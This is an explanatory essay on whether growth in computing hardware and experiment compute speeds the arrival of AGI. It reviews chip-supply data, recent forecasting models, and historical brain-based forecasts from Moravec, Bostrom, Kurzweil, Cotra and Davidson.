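# Computing hardware, parallel AI experiments and forecasts of near-term AGI

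## The argument that more computing hardware brings AGI sooner

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Many forecasters expect it within a few years, and many of their forecasts assume that the supply of computing hardware will keep growing. The argument is that AI researchers find out what works by running experiments on specialised chips, so a lab with more chips can try more ideas in the same month. As long as the supply of chips keeps growing, the discoveries that lead to AGI should therefore come sooner than they otherwise would.

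The date in an AGI forecast depends heavily on how the forecaster defines AGI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a series of milestones used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They start with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and run up to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets its threshold at systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, avoids the term and measures a *time horizon*, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a stated reliability. An Automated Coder could exist while AI is still a poor lawyer, so two people who agree about the technology can give AGI dates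 years apart.

### What an AI experiment is

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the network predicts text well. Before training, engineers must make many choices, such as how to structure the network, which texts to use and in what proportions, and how quickly to adjust the parameters. In an experiment, they test one of these choices by changing it, training a model, and comparing the result with a model trained without the change.

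Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) records the process in unusual detail. Hugging Face, a company that publishes open AI models, wanted to build SmolLM3, a model small enough for a phone, with 3 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text. For most tests of the network's design, its engineers used a smaller model with 1 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens of training text, which eight Nvidia H100 chips could train in about a day and a half. To test a new design for one component, they retrained the smaller model with only that component changed. They then compared how well the two versions predicted text and how they scored on short exams in science, common sense and general knowledge. Changing one component at a time let them tell which change caused an improvement. The team ran over 100 of these tests, which engineers call ablations,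 and advises others to add each helpful change to the baseline before starting the next test.

Researchers can't simply work out on paper which choices will improve a model, partly because intuition about these systems has a poor record. Hugging Face reports that training on scientific papers, which look like ideal material, doesn't make models stronger and can even hurt small ones. Training on Wikipedia lowers a model's prediction error because Wikipedia is easy to predict, but it doesn't necessarily make the model more capable. The choices also interact, so judging each one separately doesn't show how well they will work together. Theory does offer some help, because performance tends to follow a smooth curve as training grows. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI still had to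 train those smaller models to find the curve.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation available or used. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in units of a standard chip such as the H100. An *experiment* here is any training or evaluation run done to learn whether an idea works. The *final run* produces the model a company releases. *Experiment compute* is the part of a lab's compute that goes into experiments, and *frontier scale* is the size of the largest training runs at the time.

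### The argument in five steps

1. The world's supply of AI hardware keeps growing fast.
2. The leading labs get more compute, and put much of it into experiments.
3. Their researchers, human or AI, run more experiments at once, and larger ones.
4. They find good ideas sooner.
5. AGI arrives sooner.

Chip sales are the most direct evidence on step 1. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates in its *Data Insights* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. That is still very fast compared with any other industry. How long it can last depends on chip factories, electricity and investors' patience.

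A larger world supply of chips helps a lab's researchers only if the lab acquires some of those chips and doesn't use them all to serve customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, but they can't do so indefinitely. Epoch AI notes that once the top labs hold a much larger share of the world's compute, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the industry makes chips. The evidence for step 2 of the argument comes from company budgets and estimates of how labs divide their compute.

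On step 3, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. This fits the argument, because OpenAI's compute had grown a lot since 2025. But its researchers' use of AI coding agents had also grown a lot, and the figure can't separate the two effects. Step 3 also depends on how much compute experiments need and which ideas researchers can test at small scale. If every useful experiment had to run at frontier scale, a lab that tripled both its chips and the size of its largest runs could run only as many experiments as before.

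Step 4 seems the most open to challenge. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Extra chips speed up the running but do much less for the other three, unless AI systems on those chips do that work too. And a test that takes a day and a half alone takes just as long when ninety-nine others run beside it. Researchers care about *iteration time*, the time from having an idea to having a result that can guide the next idea, and Hugging Face names speed of iteration as what consistently sets successful training teams apart. Progress also depends on *research taste*, skill at choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them. A lab without it can use any number of chips to run tests and learn nothing from them. Evidence on step 4 comes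 from the timing of real experiments, economists' estimates of how well labour and compute replace each other, and lab researchers' reports of their own constraints.

Step 5 depends on *algorithmic progress*, meaning improvements that let a model reach the same ability with less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that such progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Forecasters multiply this gain by the growth in physical training compute to get the growth in *effective compute*. If a lab triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, its effective compute grows ninefold.

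Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) criticizes forecasts that use the human brain as a yardstick for assuming that brain-sized compute leads to AGI, which no one has demonstrated. Cunningham and colleagues raise a separate concern that AI might improve quickly at narrow work with checkable answers, such as making training code more efficient, without a matching gain in the broad abilities that most definitions of AGI require. Forecasting models that convert research speed into dates supply the numbers for this step of the argument, and the track record of past forecasts is one check on those models.

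### Three uses for the same chips

"Hardware drives AI progress" can mean several different things, and people confuse them. One meaning is that more compute makes a single model more capable. Forethought observes that GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense. In this sense, more hardware allows a bigger training run or lets the finished model think for longer, and neither requires a new idea.

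More hardware also lets labs run more AI workers. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a frontier model can later run many copies at once. Forethought estimated in 2025 that they could probably run hundreds of thousands. Labs already use some of their compute this way. In mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work.

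AI companies can also use hardware to test ideas, which is the use that the five steps depend on. They appear to use a lot of it this way. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments take about 90% of research and development compute and final training runs about 10%. The 90% is probably an upper limit on the share that tests ideas, because some of the work before a final run is production rather than research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists what AI companies do with compute before a final run, including generating synthetic training data and training models that never reach the public.

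The three uses compete for the same chip time. The competition is strongest between AI workers and experiments, because more AI researchers think of more things to test while occupying chips that could run the tests. OpenAI reported in July 2026, in a statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. That share probably started out tiny, so it may still be modest. But a lab can add a great deal of hardware and have less of it go to experiments than the total increase would suggest.

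### A strong claim and a weak claim

The argument contains two claims. The weaker claim is that AGI will come sooner with more hardware growth than with less. The stronger claim is that short timelines, meaning forecasts of AGI within a few years, would be wrong without hardware growth.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn something close to the strong claim into a model. Write A for the efficiency of algorithms and E for experiment compute. Algorithms improve at a rate

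dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how far extra experiment compute speeds up discovery and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The time horizon of AI agents, in turn, depends on A multiplied by training compute. Suppose that experiment compute and training compute both grow in line with a lab's total research compute. Then everything on the right-hand side scales together, and the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. Halve the growth rate of compute and the growth rate of the time horizon halves too.

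OpenAI's own spending projections imply that compute will grow at its past pace until about 2028 and then slow. With those projections as input, the forecast date for AI agents that complete month-long tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. For agents that complete them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

Those are big delays, but the model assumes much of what the strong claim asserts. In its main version, experiment compute is the only input to discovery, and research labour, human or artificial, has no effect, as the authors acknowledge. They checked part of the model against two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the model requires. This supports the link between training compute and ability but does not test the link between experiments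 and better algorithms.

Even if the model is correct, the slowdown barely delays milestones that would be reached before it begins, and the delays are longer for harder milestones. Under the equation, algorithms keep improving even if no new chips arrive and E stays fixed, but the percentage rate of improvement shrinks each year. A forecast of AGI in 2027 therefore depends much less on the hardware trend than a forecast of AGI in 2032.

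Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim. Forethought argues that AI could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving its software on fixed hardware, though it still thinks that growing hardware would make very fast progress more likely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that present trends will lead to an AI that can design its own successor, "given enough compute". But the weak claim would be true whether having less hardware delayed AGI by three months or by fifteen years, and the length of the delay is most of what matters to anyone planning around AGI.

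Some critics of the argument say that hardware growth will falter because chip production, electricity or money will run short. Others say that software progress does not need hardware growth, because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs and small tests can stand in for large ones. Both could be right, in which case AGI could still arrive soon even if hardware growth slows. If only the first criticism is right, research may hit a *compute bottleneck*, where extra research labour adds little because there is too little compute to test new ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which uses data from four leading AI firms, concludes that the answer depends heavily on how large the experiments must be. If they must be at frontier scale, compute may keep limiting research even after AI has automated the intellectual work.

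## How earlier AGI forecasts relied on hardware growth

Forecasters tied the date of human-level AI to computing hardware decades before anyone trained a large language model. Most estimated when a computer would match the speed of the human brain and expected human-level AI to follow soon after. At least one also argued early on that faster computers would let researchers try more ideas. This argument matters most for today's forecasts, but for decades forecasters left it out of their calculations.

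### Matching the speed of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec started making these forecasts in the 1970s, when he was trying to get a computer at Stanford to interpret camera images. His best-known estimate, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs do a similar job. He estimated that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

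He then extrapolated from the historical fall in the price of computing and concluded that a home computer would reach this speed before 2030. He thought the biggest supercomputers would reach it much sooner, but he didn't expect anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took Moravec's figure as a lower limit and calculated an upper limit from the brain's wiring. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and got roughly 10^17 operations per second. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate fell between the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, reports in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second and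 that a $1,000 computer would match it in 2023. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used the same general method. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kurzweil and Legg each predicted in about 2000 that AGI would come in the late 2020s.

| Forecast | Operations per second to match the brain | Machine | Date for the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, built by an Apollo-scale project | About 1984 |
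| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | Supercomputer | 2010 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | Best supercomputer | 2004 to 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer | 2023 |

These are dates for hardware, and the forecasters differed on how long the software would take. Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to learn enough about the brain to copy its methods. Sources also differ on what Moravec predicted. The AI Futures Project says he predicted AGI for 2010 in his 1988 book and for 2040 in 1999, but Moravec recalled that the 1988 book gave a date of 2020 or 2030. The two accounts of the book are consistent if 2010 was the date for supercomputers and 2020 or 2030 was the date for affordable machines.

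Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998. If computers double in speed every year, that increase moves the forecast date by less than seven years. Most of the delay in his forecasts came from his changing view of who would pay for the computers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled hoping first for a national project like the Moon landings, then for a supercomputer built with the sort of effort that goes into nuclear weapons, and finally for machines that ordinary researchers could afford.

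### Thirty years at the same speed

AI improved very little while computers became enormously faster, which seems to conflict with the idea that better hardware brings better AI. Moravec argued in 1998 that this happened because AI researchers never got the faster computers. He wrote that general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program still ran at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) at the end of that period.

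The computing power available to a single AI program barely grew between the late 1950s and 1990, because funding shrank while the number of research groups grew. In the late 1950s AI centres had some of the largest computers in existence. They later moved to machines costing a few million dollars, then to $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. Each new machine was much cheaper than the last and about equally fast. After 1990 the power available to a single program began doubling every year, and it reached 500 MIPS by 1998. By then programs were recognising speech and driving vehicles across the country. Computer chess improved throughout the whole period, and it always had access to the fastest machines because companies liked the publicity.

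In *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) was unconvinced by Moravec. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they knew a lack of computing power held those fields back. They had instead chosen problems where they thought the shortage was of knowledge, and Moravec's examples provided little evidence about those. Hanson also asked whose computer mattered, because if it was the typical researcher's, a government could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest.

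Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in such an extreme case, but held that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" at the time. His history shows that a lack of computing power could have held AI back, but not how much faster the field would have moved with more of it, since the successes he listed came from the problems most likely to benefit from added computing power.

### Hardware as a way to try more ideas

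The trial-and-error argument goes back at least to Moravec (1976). In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, he complained that researchers spent their time looking for clever shortcuts because their computers were too slow for simple methods. With more power, he wrote, rival schemes "could be compared by experiment", and the results would often suggest improvements. Better programs would then help researchers write still better ones. He compared this to aviation, where engineers refined wing shapes most effectively after flying some bad aeroplanes. He repeated the argument almost word for word in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978).

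Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy thought that existing computers might be enough for human-level intelligence if people knew how to program them, and that existing ideas might fail even with a billion times more computing power. By Moravec's own figures, the standard AI computer of the day needed 160,000 seconds to process one picture as thoroughly as the human visual system does, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy argued that if Moravec really knew a brute-force solution to vision, he could run it slowly and show that it worked.

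That is a good objection to the claim that only speed was missing, but it is much weaker against the argument about experiments. At 160,000 seconds per picture, or nearly two days, a researcher could process about 200 pictures a year, which is very few for finding out which of several methods works best. McCarthy partly agreed, granting that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in computing power that Moravec wanted.

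In 1998 Moravec put his intuition into numbers in response to Hanson's questions. He imagined 1,000 researchers whose computers double in speed each year and reach the brain's level in year 20. If their employer fires half of them and spends the savings on hardware, the remaining researchers' computers reach that level in year 19. With only ten researchers left, each using a supercomputer, this happens in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, because discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets."

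In this model, more researchers mean more lottery tickets. Faster computers determine when AI becomes possible, but they no longer let each researcher test more ideas, as they did in his 1976 essay. Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, a formula giving the rate of successful trials for any combination of researchers and computing power. Without one, nobody could tell whether to spend the next million dollars on salaries or machines. He added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop AI research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

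Like Moravec, Bostrom blamed slow computers for the stagnation of AI in the 1970s and 1980s, but he expected faster computers to help neuroscience research, by letting scientists run bigger simulations of the brain.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a version of the hardware argument in which computers will cheaply exceed the brain's power within a few decades, human-level software will probably follow within two decades of that, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post summarising their talk, Anders Sandberg wrote that critics usually attack the step from hardware to software. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally dramatic gain in machine intelligence. Moravec's account of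 underpowered AI labs could explain the slower progress in machine intelligence up to 1990, but not in the two decades after.

Sandberg's explanation was that some research steps must happen in order. People have to design an experiment, run it and wait for the result before moving on, so 10,000 people probably can't do in one year what 1,000 people do in ten. If so, software could lag far behind hardware, and when the first human-level AI arrived, there would be enough spare computers to run many copies of it immediately. AGI researcher Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore were more optimistic in IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. They used a list by Sandberg of possible limits on how fast an AI could improve itself, including experiments and hardware, to argue against the sceptics.

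Measurements of past progress partly supported both sides. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware in fields such as chess, Go and factoring large numbers. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and roughly half of that appeared to come from faster machines. But Grace mostly had data on results, because nobody had kept good records of the effort behind them. Her figures can't show how many of the better algorithms existed only because programmers had faster computers to test them on.

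### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec had used comparisons with the brain to estimate how fast a computer must be to run a human-level mind. In a 2020 report usually called Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead used such comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train one.

Cotra began with the size of a neural network that could do what the brain does. She estimated how many examples such a network would need to learn from, and multiplied to get the total computation needed for training. The answer depended heavily on how far ahead the system must be able to plan, so she calculated it for planning horizons from seconds to years. She also included estimates made in very different ways. One of them, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) recounts, was all the calculation done by animal brains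 over the whole of evolution, about 10^45 FLOP. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra weighted each estimate by how plausible she found it and combined them.

She then projected how much training compute a developer could afford each year, based on growth in spending and falling chip prices. Better algorithms would also halve the amount needed every two to three years. In her model, AGI becomes likely once developers can afford the compute they need. According to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, the report gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

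In this model, more hardware brings AGI closer because it allows a larger training run. Algorithms improve at a steady rate set in advance, so a lab that doubled its experiments would not make discoveries any sooner.

### Davidson's model adds experiments

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 removed that limitation. It kept Cotra's way of estimating how much compute AGI needs, but made the speed of research depend on what goes into it. The AI Futures Project describes the main parts, which form a loop:

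1. The model divides the research behind AI software and hardware into many tasks. It assumes that AI can do 20% of them well before it can do all of them, and sets how much more effective compute the full 100% requires.
2. The effective compute of the best AI system determines what share of the tasks AI can do at a given moment.
3. That share, the compute available to run AI workers and the compute available for experiments together determine how much research gets done.
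4. The research makes software more efficient, though each further gain takes more research than the one before.
5. Together with any growth in training compute, this raises effective compute, and the model returns to step 2.

The model includes experiment compute at step 3. If a lab acquires more chips for experiments, its algorithms improve faster, even if its largest training run stays the same size. This is close to the production function that Hanson had asked for 25 years earlier, with AI workers added to the human ones. Users of the model must still choose how easily compute and labour can replace each other and how quickly ideas get harder to find, so the model doesn't establish how much experiments matter.

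According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in about 2040 with his preferred settings. Astral Codex Ten gives the date as 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's version, which did not include the feedback from AI to research. In either account, the feedback brought the predicted date forward by about a decade.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay is an imaginary debate with a series of forecasters, from Moravec to Open Philanthropy, and its subtitle calls biology-inspired forecasting "The Trick That Never Works". Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, and not knowing either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast.

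Yudkowsky argues that estimates of the brain's computation don't show how much AGI would need, because evolution built the brain by methods quite unlike an engineer's. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers obviously use energy differently. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people miss this only because they understand computation less well. He also cites a joke, attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Open Philanthropy's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050, which was then about thirty years away.

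Cotra had allowed for growing knowledge by assuming that the compute requirement halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and tested the assumption on the past. At that rate, algorithms would have become roughly 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone with 50 times as much compute should have been able to match the AI of 2021 using only the techniques of 2006, before most of modern deep learning existed. He found that absurd, and expected researchers to reach AGI by some new route instead of a more efficient version of the one in the report.

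Defenders of Bio Anchors answered that the report was meant to bound the date of AGI more than to pinpoint it. If training a brain-sized network by known methods becomes affordable around 2050, discovering a cheaper method can only bring AGI forward. This is a reasonable way to use the brain as a reference point, but it makes the median closer to a latest likely date, and it works only if known methods would succeed at that size. Yudkowsky expected AGI earlier than Cotra did, so he accepted the direction of the argument but objected to treating 2050 as the middle of the range.

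### How the old forecasts look in 2026

Cotra and Davidson were about right on hardware but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. John Crox compared their assumptions with Epoch AI's data and found that both had come close on spending and the price of computing, Astral Codex Ten reports. But they had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%, a threefold improvement. Training compute also grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. They had expected effective compute to grow only 3.6-fold.

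Errors in a growth rate compound each year. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times more effective compute than was available in 2020. Reaching that level would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, but about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved to 2030. The AI Futures Project also says that updated versions point to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

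Cotra warned that she had researched algorithmic progress less than any other part of her model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the compute needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for AGI because she expected progress towards it to be harder than progress on a narrow test. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on problems where researchers have already made the easy gains.

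Yudkowsky's test against 2006 had therefore identified the weakest number in Cotra's report. His larger claim, that nobody could usefully graph the growth of knowledge, has held up less well. Astral Codex Ten concludes that progress has been fairly smooth and that no new approach has displaced deep learning. With one number corrected, Cotra's method would have given a date close to current forecasts.

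The AI Futures Project looks at older forecasts and finds that matching compute to the brain has "a surprisingly good track record". It says Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg in particular hold up well against what their contemporaries would probably have said. That seems fair as a comparison between forecasters, since someone who said in 2000 that AGI would come in the late 2020s looks better now than someone who said it would take centuries. But AGI hasn't arrived, so the verdict compares old forecasts mainly with newer ones. The group's own model bases its compute requirement on trends in AI test results rather than on the brain.

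The good record also depends on which forecasts are counted. Moravec's date of about 1984 was wrong, and so was the date of 2010. Bostrom noted in a 2005 postscript that a supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second that year, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. When forecasts extend the same exponential trend to different targets, some will probably be close to the right year.

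Moravec's calculation also left out training, which accounts for most of the cost of modern AI. A computer running at 10^14 operations per second would need about 32 years to carry out the 10^23 operations that went into training GPT-3. A computer matching Kurzweil's larger estimate of the brain would need about two months, so the result depends heavily on an estimate that nobody could check. Moravec did foresee that factories would train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times more powerful than the robots' own. But he based his date on the price of the computer that would run the finished program. He expected AI to arrive only once that computer was cheap, whereas AI companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute.

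He was right about the more general point that access to computing power mattered far more than McCarthy believed. Programs that had seemed hopeless on slow machines began to work on fast ones. By Epoch AI's figures, hardware accounts for slightly more than half of the recent doublings in effective compute, and algorithms account for the rest.

These forecasts give little evidence about how much experiments help research. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg derived their brain-based dates from the speed of computers, and Cotra derived hers from the cost of training. Those dates could all be right even if extra experiments did nothing for research. Davidson's model does include experiments, but its date of 2030 comes from using the growth rates that Epoch AI measured. If AGI came that year, its arrival would support those rates without showing how much of the progress in algorithms came from having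 more chips to test them on. Since 2020, algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra and Davidson expected, while spending and chip prices have moved roughly as they predicted, which is slight evidence against a simple version of the argument.

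## How fast computing supply is growing and what limits it

Cotra and Davidson forecast hardware fairly well by extending past trends in spending and chip prices. Those trends can't all continue at the same pace, because a company can triple its computing budget in a year but a new chip factory takes four or five years to build.

### What a lab's growth consists of

The compute a lab adds in a year depends on how much computing power a dollar of chips provides, how much the world spends on AI chips, and what share of those chips the lab gets. Multiplying the growth factors of all three gives the growth factor of the lab's yearly additions.

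Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Its researchers divided the peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers still spent most of their money on Nvidia's H100 generation, and then rose to nearly 100% a year as they switched to its successor, Blackwell.

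World spending has grown faster than that. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to $39 billion for 2023, $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025, so spending tripled in 2024 and grew 1.6-fold in 2025. Sales estimates for 2026 are incomplete, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power sold is still growing 2.5-fold a year. Since calculation per dollar is growing 1.49-fold a year, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold.

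Some labs have also taken a growing share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI added 4.8 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. The total computing power of AI chips sold grew 3.1-fold between those years, which implies that OpenAI's share of new chips grew about 1.5-fold. This last estimate is the roughest, because chips sold late in one year are often not in use until the next.

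| Yearly growth in | 2024 to 2025 | Recent trend, if OpenAI's share stays constant | The same, if world spending also stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation per dollar | 1.91× | 1.49× | 1.49× |
| World spending on AI chips | 1.63× | 1.68× | 1× |
| OpenAI's share of new chips | 1.54× | 1× | 1× |
| Compute that OpenAI adds | 4.8× | 2.5× | 1.5× |

Better chips accounted for about 40% of the growth in OpenAI's computing supply in 2025, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from the world spending more and from OpenAI getting a larger share of what the world bought.

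Growth in the labs' share of the world's AI chips will probably end before the other sources of growth do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million, so the five labs had at most about 40%. If they raised their share by half each year, they would use every AI chip in the world within two or three years.

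Until then, a lab can grow by outbidding other users for compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. Five of these companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX now also leases some of its data-centre capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google.

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips was doubling every seven months. In October, it reported that the capacity sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. The gap between the two rates reflects this difference in what they measure, not a sharp slowdown during 2026. The total grew faster than sales because the large sales of 2024 and 2025 added to a small starting stock. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually settle at the same rate.

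There may be some real slowing as well. Epoch AI finds signs that sales growth has weakened further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. It could also be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had started shipping but was not yet in the company's sales figures for the quarter ending in July.

### How long spending can keep rising

Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If this investment kept growing 1.7-fold a year while the economy grew by 2%, it would pass 10% of output in early 2030 and exceed the whole economy before 2035. This is a crude calculation because it applies a worldwide growth rate for chips to a broader American category. But any starting share near 1% gives a similar result,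 and the result would change much only if the economy grew far faster, which AGI itself might cause.

The companies paying for the data centres may hit a financial limit sooner. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. Beyond that point they must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same rate. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion in August and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute growth, but growth now depends more on whether lenders and shareholders expect AI to pay off.

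Compute will keep growing after spending stops outgrowing the economy. If spending were flat and chips kept improving at the recent rate, annual sales of computing power would still grow about 1.5-fold a year, down from 2.5-fold. Chip improvement would then matter much more than it does today.

### Factories, memory, power and buildings

However much buyers spend, they can add compute only as fast as suppliers can make the parts. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most advanced processors in its fabrication plants, or fabs. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that TSMC had produced one to two million H100s in 2024. Expanding an existing fab takes TSMC about two years because the most advanced equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then need time to install it and reduce the number of faulty chips. Building a new fab takes four to five years, including permits.

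Output has still risen quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which produces TPU chips with Google, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful designs.

A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory placed beside it to supply data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. Both the memory and the packaging seem to be in short supply, although the evidence is second-hand. VoxBooster, a website that compiles industry statistics, reports that high-bandwidth memory is sold out through 2026, citing the research firm TrendForce and the memory maker SK hynix. It also reports that TSMC is expanding its main packaging line towards 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and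 still can't meet demand. A shortage of either would limit the output of finished chips even if the fabs had spare capacity.

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, comparable to the state of New York. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Newer chips ease the problem because they do more calculation per watt. Since 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power capacity has doubled only every ten months. Even with that improvement, 2.5-fold growth in chip sales raises the power needed for each year's new chips about 1.7-fold.

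Building data centres also takes time. Epoch AI finds that developers can build one that draws a gigawatt, enough power for roughly a million American homes, in about two years. One such site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, cost about $35 billion.

### Epoch AI's lead-time argument

In 2025, Epoch AI predicted from these delays that growth in compute would soon slow. It argued that because investors aren't sure a thousandfold increase in compute would pay off, they expand in stages rather than ordering it all at once. They build, release products and see what the products earn before deciding whether to build more. As the stages get larger, each is limited by something that takes longer to supply, so investors wait longer to judge the result.

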